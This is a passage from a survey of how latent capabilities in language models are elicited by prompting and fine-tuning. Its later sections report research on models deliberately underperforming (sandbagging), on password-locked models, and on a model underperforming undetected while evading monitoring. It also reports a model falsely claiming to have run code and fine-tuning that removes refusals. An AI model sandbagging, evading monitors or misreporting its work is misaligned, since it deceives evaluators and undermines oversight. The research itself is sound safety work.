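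Other parts of the examples mattered more. Taking the input sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Dropping the pairing of inputs with labels removed most or all of the benefit. Performance rose little after about eight examples. Min and colleagues infer that the models had already learned, for instance, that favourable reviews go with the word "positive", and needed the examples mostly to learn the format and the possible answers. The number of examples such a model needs would therefore largely measure how hard it is to convey what an answer should look like.

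Other researchers soon found that this result depends heavily on the task. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), accuracy over 17 datasets fell by about 0.31 points for every percentage point of labels made wrong, so making half the labels wrong would lower it by about 15 points. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J scored up to 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Labels made little difference mostly on tasks where the model was barely better than chance. In those cases, insensitivity to the labels may mean that the model can't do the task, whereas Min and colleagues inferred the opposite from their averages. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) also reports that random labels clearly hurt performance on almost all datasets when the examples closely resemble the test case.

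Reversing the labels tests redirection more directly, because a model must go against what it learned in pretraining. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) gave models 16 examples per class with "positive" and "negative" swapped, then scored their answers by the normal meanings. A model that follows the examples should score below 50 per cent. Small models mostly kept to the normal meanings. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, so it usually gave the reversed answer. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMa and Falcon models also usually do significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones.

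Fine-tuning on tasks written as instructions made this redirection harder. When the examples had reversed labels, Google's PaLM matched the original labels as little as 31 per cent of the time, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. Yet Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" from examples, by 9.6 points for the smallest model. Both tasks require distinguishing favourable sentences from unfavourable ones and learning new labels. Flan-PaLM could do this, so its trouble with reversed labels probably comes from a stronger expectation that "positive" means positive. The 16 examples per class may also have been too few to overcome that expectation. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small instruction-tuned model, longer prompts with rearranged sentiment labels and obtained results similar to their main ones.

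### Sensitivity to wording, order and format

The number of examples a model needs in its prompt also depends on details unrelated to the task. Xie and colleagues tested sets of four examples in all 24 possible orders, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points within a set. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the character that separates the examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. It also cites a 2024 finding that models become much less sensitive to order when they receive hundreds of examples. Measurements of how few examples a model needs are therefore least reliable when the number is small.

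A prompt's wording matters even when the prompt contains no examples. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with 7 billion weights lost 6 to 10 points on multiple-choice science questions when the questions were paraphrased.

Newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can be much less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another described an expert and prescribed a method, and a third demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0. Scores this high leave little room for variation, but the two smallest models, which scored around 57 and 63 per cent, also varied by no more than 1.5 points.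 Ku varied the instructions but not the number of worked examples, so the result doesn't show how reasoning models respond to few-shot prompts.

Wording made a large difference even on a simpler task. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described the order of between 4 and 1,024 people by comparing neighbours, then asked models about the two people at the ends. When "in front of" and "behind" became "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1 to 70.9 per cent, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4 to 86.2, reversing their ranking. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78 per cent of the left-right questions, although "yes" was correct for half, so much of its drop may reflect a tendency to answer yes.

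Those models answered with little or no reasoning. Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4 at several levels of reasoning effort, on the front-behind questions and on equivalent versions with some comparisons turned round:

| Reasoning effort | Original wording (%) | Equivalent wording (%) | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 0 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 1,014 to 1,545 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 2,052 to 3,455 |

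With 2,048 people, however, the high setting scored 94.0 per cent on the original wording and 65.0 per cent on the equivalent one. Those questions also differed in presentation, so the extra length may not be the only cause. In the table, GPT-5.4 improved by more than 20 points without any extra examples. Counting only the prompt's tokens would therefore understate the resources used, because it leaves out the thousands of tokens the model itself generates.

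Jiang and Zhai call a model competent only if it answers correctly in every equivalent wording, across the whole family of problems. Under the Codex definition, a model counts as capable if one prompt brings out the skill. GPT-4.1 can therefore be capable of putting people in order by the Codex definition and still fail the stricter test. An experimenter has to try several prompts to find either the best result, which shows what the model can do under favourable conditions, or the spread of results, which shows how much a user can rely on it.

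### Capabilities that ordinary prompts miss

A model may also have a capability that it never shows until asked directly. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, looked for solutions that relied on miracles, unexplained coincidences or other causes outside the normal course of events. For each of ten situations, GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each wrote five stories and five pieces of practical advice. None of the 300 outputs contained such a solution. When Shigemura asked for such solutions directly, the models produced them in 80 to 87 per cent of 90 trials.

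A plain request was therefore enough to redirect the models, and their ordinary output would not have revealed the capability. But the comparison does not isolate willingness, because listing examples of divine intervention is a different task from building a story around one. Shigemura suggests that training on human preferences suppressed these solutions. Without a comparison with models that lack such training, it is just as possible that realistic endings are much more common responses to prompts about missed deadlines and workplace conflicts. Shigemura also classified all the outputs alone, counted doubtful cases as realistic, used web interfaces without knowing the exact model versions, and did not preregister the capability check.

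Even a direct request sometimes fails. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training images. The request was a list of numbers giving size and colour. In some of five training runs, the generators could produce small blue circles almost perfectly on request after about 8,000 training steps, but in others they never learned to.

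Park and colleagues then made the request in two other ways: they asked for a stronger blue than the generator had been trained on, or they added the internal pattern for "blue" while the generator was running. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, and neither worked much earlier. If the methods had supplied the missing skill, they should also have worked on generators with less training. The part of the network that processes requests apparently caught up later. When Park and colleagues transplanted that part from a fully trained generator into earlier versions, ordinary requests began to work at about the same point as the other two methods.

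A similar gap appeared in an image generator trained on photographs of celebrities. After 2 million training steps, it still couldn't produce women with hats when prompted, a combination missing from its training images. Changing its internal activity did produce them, and the accuracy of this method began rising at about 500,000 steps. Judged by ordinary prompts alone, the generator would seem impossible to redirect to this task for at least 1.5 million steps after it had acquired the capability.

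Most of these experiments used tiny artificial images with two or three independent properties, and Park and colleagues only hypothesize that the findings extend to other generative models. The internal method also requires knowing which pattern stands for "blue", and the equivalent pattern for a complex skill in a language model is much harder to find. Still, the results show a case where a model failed under an ordinary prompt because the request was poorly connected to the skill. The same failure could occur in a model deliberately trained to withhold a skill.

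## Fine-tuning to bring out hidden capabilities

Evaluators who test language models for dangerous skills can make the same mistake as someone who judged the celebrity image generator by ordinary prompts. A model that answers questions about computer hacking badly might do much better with another prompt, better tools or a little more training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one test set-up if it leaves out how the evaluators tried to bring those capabilities out. It cites Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, which observed that models that fail when given only a question often succeed under better conditions.

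Elicitation means bringing out a capability that a model already has. Fine-tuning does this by changing the model's weights so that good answers become more likely under ordinary prompts. It can also remove the model's tendency to refuse. But fine-tuning can also teach new skills, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model had the skill before.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

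Evaluators mostly use two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with good answers, called demonstrations, and train the model to imitate the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a person or program scores them to provide the reward.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the supervised fine-tuning objective raises the probability of whatever the demonstrations contain, wherever they came from. Training brings out the desired behaviour efficiently if the demonstrations cover it densely, but gives the model no way to discover it if they contain no trace of it. If a much better method produced the demonstrations, the model may begin to do things it rarely or never did before.

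Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator, but it needs a reliable way to score answers, and the model has to succeed occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Reinforcement learning can miss a skill that a model has but almost never uses, because the model must produce a good answer before training can reinforce it. In 640 attempts, a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 99.8 per cent chance of producing at least one good answer, compared with 0.06 per cent for a model that succeeds once in a million tries.

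### Password-locked models

Evaluators usually can't tell whether elicitation has recovered everything a model can do, because they don't know its true ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem with models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise answer about as well as a much weaker model. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so the experimenters can see how close fine-tuning gets to that score without the password.

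Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the skill. If the task is to translate French words, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French dictionary. A capability is hidden from an evaluator who knows no prompt that works. This definition is narrower than the one in the Codex paper, which also counts skills that light fine-tuning brings out. It suits the experiment because it gives a standard for checking fine-tuning.

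They used models with 7 billion weights on four main tasks:

| Task | Number of problems | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Often one, for most of the hidden performance |
| Solving maths problems | 12,500 | Often one, for most of the hidden performance |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | Few, but the score stayed below the password score |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 15,439 | A few hundred |

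On every task except MMLU, 512 demonstrations were hardly better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a multiple-choice answer and is harder to memorise. A letter that picks out one of four options carries at most 2 bits. So MMLU's need for hundreds of demonstrations doesn't show that the knowledge it tests was harder to recover than the ability to write code.

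The models fell short on code explanations because they could not imitate the reference explanations well. Using demonstrations from the strong model whose performance the password unlocked brought scores very close to the password score. A good demonstration therefore has to be both correct and something the model can imitate.

Poor demonstrations limited what the models could recover. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned them on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes. The tuned models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, so it might not have revealed any hidden skills beyond those of that predecessor. The same problem arises whenever a model's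 hidden ability exceeds that of every available demonstrator, including people.

### Recovery without demonstrations of the same skill

Evaluators may have good demonstrations for only some of the skills they want to test, so Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models on 512 demonstrations from one category and tested them on others. In maths, demonstrations from one topic or difficulty level recovered full performance on the rest. Recovery also generalized between MMLU subjects, though less evenly, and between maths and coding. It usually generalized even when each category had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

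Maths solutions can hardly teach a model to program, so if its coding score rises after fine-tuning on them, that is good evidence that it could already code. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the models represent correctness in general more prominently than correctness in a particular subject, such as biology. If so, the demonstrations mostly changed how good an answer the models tried to give in any subject.

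Greenblatt and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They used expert iteration, in which the model answers 640 problems, trains on the best 64 answers and repeats, here 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing and explaining code. It worked less well on maths, where the locked models were so rarely right that they had few correct answers to train on. When the locked models produced only random tokens, reinforcement learning failed, as the formula above predicts. Models that first trained briefly to imitate a few answers of middling quality often reached high scores in fewer steps of reinforcement learning.

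Some of these locks may have been fragile, since training on a few weak answers, like those the locked model already gave, slightly raised its score on two of the four tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues estimate that this effect explains only a small part of their main results. In a toy task, they also had small networks apply chains of simple functions to numbers. Networks locked throughout training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as networks locked afterwards, but still needed few.

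### When one demonstration does too much

Later work repeated the test on larger models, with evaluators who didn't know which models were locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave evaluators five models and asked them to find any that scored below their true ability. The two that did, called Cedar and Oak, were both derived from a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

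Prompting did not reliably elicit hidden capabilities. Wherever Cedar or Oak had underperformed, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration, repeated many times, raised scores to at least the level reached with the password. On a set of hacking challenges, fine-tuning raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The other 22 points must come from something besides hidden ability, such as better use of the tools. Part of the gain may also come from the evaluators keeping whichever stage of training gave the highest score.

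Models without locked capabilities also improved. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and a smaller comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. One demonstration raised most models' scores at noughts and crosses to nearly 100 per cent. But the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen, without understanding the game. The high scores are therefore not good evidence of efficient elicitation.

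The evaluators classified only two of the five models correctly, even after being allowed to train them. Single-demonstration training was still the best detection method they tried. It is better suited to making sure a model performs well than to showing whether it was underperforming beforehand.

Recovery also carried over from one skill to another less reliably than Greenblatt and colleagues had found. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and one demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's scores by 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 at noughts and crosses. Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges, and demonstrations of other tasks barely raised its score. An evaluator looking for a narrowly hidden skill may therefore need to demonstrate that same skill, which requires already suspecting that the model has it.

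Training the models to stop refusing requests did not help either, and it made them worse at most tests. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on multiple-choice and coding tasks. Taylor and colleagues cite it as a case where anti-refusal training did recover locked performance, and they note that earlier studies often trained on requests much closer to the tests. Two experiments can both report "fine-tuning" even though the training in one reveals far more about the task than the training in the other.

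### Worst-case fine-tuning of open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune it, so tests of the published version may understate what it could be made to do. In 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI studied this risk by trying to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on further training but could not build such a model from scratch.

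They first used reinforcement learning to remove refusals. This brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while maintaining general ability. They then trained separate versions on biology and cybersecurity tasks. The biology version improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused and could browse the web. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the tuned version beat the human expert baseline. The tuned version still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, despite targeted training.

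Cybersecurity training made little difference. The tuned model did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Training could not help by removing refusals, because the original had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate a stronger model's successes, as well as several ways of choosing among repeated attempts. None added more than four points.

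On average, the tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be under its "High" risk threshold in both fields. The two models scored about the same on external biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The conclusion applies to the models available in mid-2025. The comparison also understates what rival open-weight models could do, because they did not get the same training.

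Wallace and colleagues had a different aim from Greenblatt and colleagues. They wanted to estimate harm, and for that it doesn't matter whether the attacker brings out an old skill or teaches a new one, so they could train as heavily as they liked. Their biology results are therefore weak evidence of what gpt-oss could do before the training, except for the abilities that refusals had hidden. The cybersecurity results are stronger evidence, because a model whose score barely rises after extensive training probably had little hidden ability. Even so, Wallace and colleagues note that they may have missed some, because their training sets were fairly small, their supporting software was simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

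### Elicitation in 2026

Safety evaluators still have to distinguish refusal from ignorance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for several biology tests: an ordinary score and an adjusted score that counts refusals as correct answers. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra's ordinary score was 63.33 per cent and its adjusted score was 90 per cent. Only the adjusted score exceeded OpenAI's 80 per cent threshold for concern.

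SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its calculations. Astra's two scores on the 60 questions correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and 6 mistakes. Leaving out the 16 would give 38 out of 44, or about 86 per cent. OpenAI calls its adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but the adjustment covers only refusals, so a question that Astra got wrong because of a poor prompt still counts as wrong.

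Developers can also test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI did this for more advanced biology tests. The helpful-only version did slightly better than Astra on two of three new tests and worse on the third, so refusals probably hid little of Astra's ability on these tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports several biology scores from an earlier helpful-only version. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic also says that some weaknesses in scientific reasoning, such as overoptimistic plans, may be worse in helpful-only versions, so removing refusals may weaken some abilities while revealing others.

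Anthropic also looked for deliberate underperformance in 500 transcripts from automated biology tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests. A grading model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for signs of it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evaluators in Taylor and colleagues' study also read transcripts and failed to find the locked models that way. OpenAI also reports that Astra could underperform undetected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring.

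Elicitation now covers much more than fine-tuning. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for testing models at the highest available settings, with few refusals and the best supporting software, and for fine-tuning them if the weights will be released. The framework treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives models larger token budgets and repeated attempts. It describes its results as a conservative lower bound because it leaves out more elaborate strategies, such as searches guided by an automatic checker.

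### From planted cases to natural ones

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why a planted skill may be easier to recover than a naturally hidden one. A locked model can follow a simple rule, such as performing well if the password is present, whereas a natural failure may depend on the context in more complicated ways. Their models had also been trained to do the locked tasks well, which may have made good answers unusually easy to elicit. The weak answers were imitations of strong ones, so reinforcement learning had some successes to build on. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore think their results tell us more about deliberate underperformance than about accidental failures. Taylor and colleagues add that skills may be harder to elicit from models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

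One of Greenblatt and colleagues' variations replaced the password with a change of language and notation, which is closer to a natural failure. The models solved maths problems well in English but badly in Spanish with a different notation, and a few good demonstrations in Spanish were enough to recover their performance. Natural failures can also depend on features of the prompt unrelated to the task. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated. Fine-tuning seems most likely to help in such cases, where the model already performs the skill under some conditions and good demonstrations exist.

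Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compare planted and natural cases more directly in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, though they study behaviours rather than skills. They fine-tuned only a small part of each model, on the theory that a behaviour already present needs fewer changes to the weights. In five planted cases, such as a model that failed to mention risks under certain conditions, ten prompting attacks could not distinguish the affected models from controls. Fine-tuning 5 per cent of the weights on examples of the behaviour distinguished them in all five cases.

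Kane and colleagues then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely reports having run code. An earlier search had found prompts that triggered this, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. They trained the model on examples of each behaviour, using a small set of added weights. Training all the added weights taught it all three behaviours. When they trained only 5 per cent of those weights, false reports reached 64 per cent of the level seen with full training, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

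So the method also worked on a natural behaviour, but at a different setting. Most of the planted behaviours stood out best when 3 to 10 per cent of the weights could change. Gemma, a model that expresses distress in long conversations, stood out from two other models only at 15 to 25 per cent. Kane and colleagues also chose natural behaviours that other researchers had already found, and did not test whether an auditor could discover new ones with the method.

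Skills are harder to test in this way. Kane and colleagues could assume that every model was able to write an angry reply, so they only had to measure how readily it did so. With a naturally hidden skill, an evaluator has no password score to aim for and may not have a similar model known to lack the skill. If the score rises after one demonstration, the model may have had the skill all along, or it may have copied a winning sequence of moves.

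## Telling a skill already present from one learned during tuning

Two language models might both score 25 per cent on a set of four-option questions, which is no better than guessing, and both score 95 per cent after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. One may have had the skill already and needed the examples only to learn how to answer, while the other may have learned the skill from the examples. The two models' scores match both before and after fine-tuning, so they can't show whether it elicited the skill or taught it.

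But the two models probably improved at different speeds. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures that difference in bits.

### Coding labels one at a time

Their measure uses prequential coding, a way of sending data using a model that is still learning. A model that gives the correct label a probability of p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of ¼ takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 0.87 takes about 0.2, so better predictions make shorter codes. The average number of bits per label is the model's loss, which fine-tuning on examples usually minimises.

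Suppose Alice has 1,000 questions with their labels, and Bob has only the questions. They start with identical copies of a model and agree on every detail of the training procedure. Alice encodes the first label using the model's current prediction and sends it to Bob. Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical. They repeat this for each remaining label. By the end, Bob has all the labels and an exact copy of the trained model, although Alice never sent him any weights.

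Donoway and colleagues define the excess description length as

excess = total code length − n × L,

where n is the number of labels and L is the finished model's loss on new test questions. The term n × L is what the finished model would still need to encode n new labels. The excess is therefore the information that the model took from the training labels and can use on new questions. If training makes several passes through the data, only the first pass counts towards the code length, but L comes from the model after all the passes.

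Suppose a model is tuned on 1,000 labels and its loss falls from 2 bits per label to 0.2. If the loss stays at 2 bits for the first 10 labels and then drops abruptly to 0.2, the total code length is 10 × 2 + 990 × 0.2 = 218 bits. Coding 1,000 new labels with the finished model would take 200 bits, so the excess is 18 bits. If the loss instead falls in a straight line over all 1,000 labels, it averages about 1.1 bits. The total is then about 1,100 bits and the excess about 900, which is 50 times as much for the same improvement.

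The result also depends on how many examples the experimenter uses. Here are the figures for the same two models if training stops after 10, 100 or 1,000 labels:

| Labels used | Sudden drop: total excess (bits) | Sudden drop: excess per label | Steady improvement: total excess (bits) | Steady improvement: excess per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 18 | 0.18 | 9 | 0.09 |
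| 1,000 | 18 | 0.018 | 900 | 0.9 |

After 10 labels, the steadily improving model has the smaller excess because it has hardly learned anything. The excess is zero both for a model that learns nothing and for one that was already as good as it would ever get, so an experimenter has to compare the excess with the improvement in the score. Donoway and colleagues also look at how the excess per label changes as the dataset grows. They expect it to fall from the start if the model already had the skill, and to rise for a while if the model has to learn it.

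### Surplus description length

The measure adapts an earlier one, the surplus description length. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, wanted to compare the features that different pretrained networks extract from data. They train a small new network on each set of features and ask how much it takes to reach a loss that the experimenter has chosen in advance, ε:

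surplus = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), for i = 1, 2, 3, …

Here L(i) is the expected loss on new data after training on i examples. Once the loss reaches ε and stays there, further examples add nothing.

Whitney and colleagues introduced the tolerance ε because the plain code length can rank features differently depending on the size of the dataset. In one test, networks had to recognise handwritten digits. With 60 labelled images, features from a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits gave a shorter code than features from a network trained on small photographs (94 nats against 123). With 31,936 images, the photograph features gave the shorter code (2,165 nats against 4,898). With ε set at a loss of 0.1, the surplus for the photograph features was 261 nats. The compression features never reached that loss, so their surplus is known only to be at least 1,705 nats. With 60 images, no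 set of features reached it, so an experimenter would have known not to choose yet.

They also propose counting the examples needed to reach ε, which measures how much adaptation a fixed target score requires. Reaching ε took 3,395 examples with the photograph features and 31,936 with the raw pixels.

Donoway and colleagues replace the chosen loss with the loss the finished model reaches. This makes the excess easy to calculate from an ordinary training log and a test set, without knowing the best possible loss. But it also means that models finishing at different losses are measured against different standards, and a poor learner can have a small excess simply because it stopped early. In the worked example, suppose a perfect learner could reach 0.1 bits per label. Measured against that loss over the same 1,000 labels, the surplus is 118 bits for the sudden drop and about 1,000 for the steady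 improvement. The excess is smaller in both cases because it leaves out what the model failed to learn.

### What the excess counts

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases. In one, the labels are random, so there is nothing to learn. With four equally likely labels, each takes 2 bits on average to encode, both during training and afterwards, so the expected excess is zero. This holds even if a large network memorises all the training labels, because Alice encodes each label before the network trains on it. Shuffling the labels is therefore a useful check on a real experiment, since an excess well above zero would point to a mistake in the measurement.

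A single example can sometimes be enough to identify the correct rule. Suppose a learner is considering 1,024 equally likely rules, which amounts to 10 bits of uncertainty, and one example rules out all but the correct one. Donoway and colleagues state that if there are four possible labels, such an example adds at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits to the excess, even though it removes all 10 bits of uncertainty. This limit holds for the average label but not for every label. If only one of the 1,024 rules predicted the label that appeared, the learner gave that label a probability of 1 in 1,024, so encoding it took 10 bits. Either way, learning a rule from nothing would take many more bits. Donoway and colleagues think this may be how a few examples elicit a skill. A pretrained model may be choosing between a handful of things it can already do, such as answering "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or with "a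 simple addition problem", and one example shows which is wanted.

Rare inputs have little effect on the average loss. A rule that saves 1 bit on 1 per cent of questions lowers it by only 0.01 bits. A model could therefore learn a dangerous skill that few questions require, with almost no effect on the excess. To measure such a skill, an evaluator needs training and test questions that depend on it.

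Some skills have many parts, and a model can't do well until it has seen nearly all of them. If a task involves 50 concepts and each example shows one at random, seeing them all takes about 225 examples on average. The excess per label rises as the examples come close to covering every concept, then falls afterwards. Skills like this are the main reason to expect a rising curve when tuning teaches a new skill, so a new skill with only one part might not produce one.

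Format can obscure the pattern. A model that has to write "The answer is B" learns the first three words from a few examples, whether or not it can work out the answer. The excess per label may fall while the model learns the wording and rise only later, when it starts to learn the subject. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the words that give the answer.

### One model, many possible figures

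The excess depends on the training algorithm as well as the model. Suppose that, in the worked example, a lower learning rate, which makes each change to the weights smaller, delays the sudden drop until label 200 instead of label 10. The excess then rises from 18 bits to 360, although the model had the same skill before tuning. Batch size also affects the excess. Training usually processes several examples before each change to the weights, and the code uses the same prediction rule for the whole batch. With batches of 64, the excess can't be less than 64 × 1.8 ≈ 115 bits, even if one label would have been enough.

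Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a strength, since algorithms differ in how efficiently they extract information. They advise keeping the algorithm fixed when comparing models. But the same settings may suit one model better than another, and that model will then appear to have had more of the skill before tuning.

The proof that the expected excess is never negative assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same source, and that no training step raises the expected loss on new data. Training too long on a small dataset can break the second assumption and make the excess negative.

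A small excess doesn't always indicate a hidden skill, either. In Taylor and colleagues' games of noughts and crosses, a model could win by copying the moves from one demonstration. Those moves amount to only a few bits, so the excess would be small and look like elicitation. The inference is safer when the shortest program that performs the task is too long to fit into so few bits.

### Experiments with few bits and few weights

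Donoway and colleagues tested whether real models follow these patterns on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, using Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. As the dataset grew, the excess per token fell steadily when fine-tuning elicited an existing skill, but rose at first when it taught a new one. Shuffling the labels brought the excess close to zero.

In their most informative experiment, they took a task that normally had to be taught and first trained the model on an underlying skill, such as multiplication. The information needed for the task then fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the rising curve became a falling one. As with password-locked models, the experimenters knew the skill was present because they had put it there.

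*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML 2026, extends the measurements to reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach a comparable score. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out much of a model's best performance.

An experimenter can also limit how many weights may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands of weights closed 95 per cent of it. The share of the gap closed follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained weights grows, across tasks, model families and model sizes.

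A hundred weights stored at 32 bits each hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. A new body of knowledge seems unlikely to fit in that space, so most of the recovered performance probably relied on what the rest of the network already contained. Some of it may come only from learning the answer format, since a pretrained model that keeps writing after giving the right answer can gain many points by learning to stop. The experiment also gives only an upper limit on how many weights are needed, because well-chosen weights might do better than random ones.

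Limiting the number of trained weights matters more when the model has much to learn. Donoway and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with methods that train only a small set of weights. When the skill was already present, these methods began to fall behind full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits of excess per trained weight. When the model had to learn the skill, they kept up until the excess passed about 1 bit per trained weight. Donoway and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for these thresholds.

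Ordinary fine-tuning often both draws out skills a model already has and teaches it new ones. The Alignment Forum post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes training models on their own predictions after checking these for logical consistency. With about 2,000 training examples, the best version closed 91 to 99 per cent of the performance gap between the original models and models fine-tuned on correct labels. With about 30,000 examples, the models fine-tuned on correct labels had a larger lead. A model's own predictions can't contain facts that the model lacks, so the larger set of correct labels probably also taught the models something new.

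### Does reinforcement learning teach models to reason?

Donoway and colleagues analyse only fine-tuning on labelled examples. Researchers have had the same argument about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming. This training might teach the model new ways of reasoning, or help it more reliably use what it learned in pretraining.

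Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning taught a model to reason in new ways, the model should solve problems that its base model, the version before reinforcement learning, never solves. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

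The curves can cross because training makes some solutions more common and others rarer. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of attempts, and training raises this to 90 per cent on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 2 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model almost certainly solves only one. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 kept falling.

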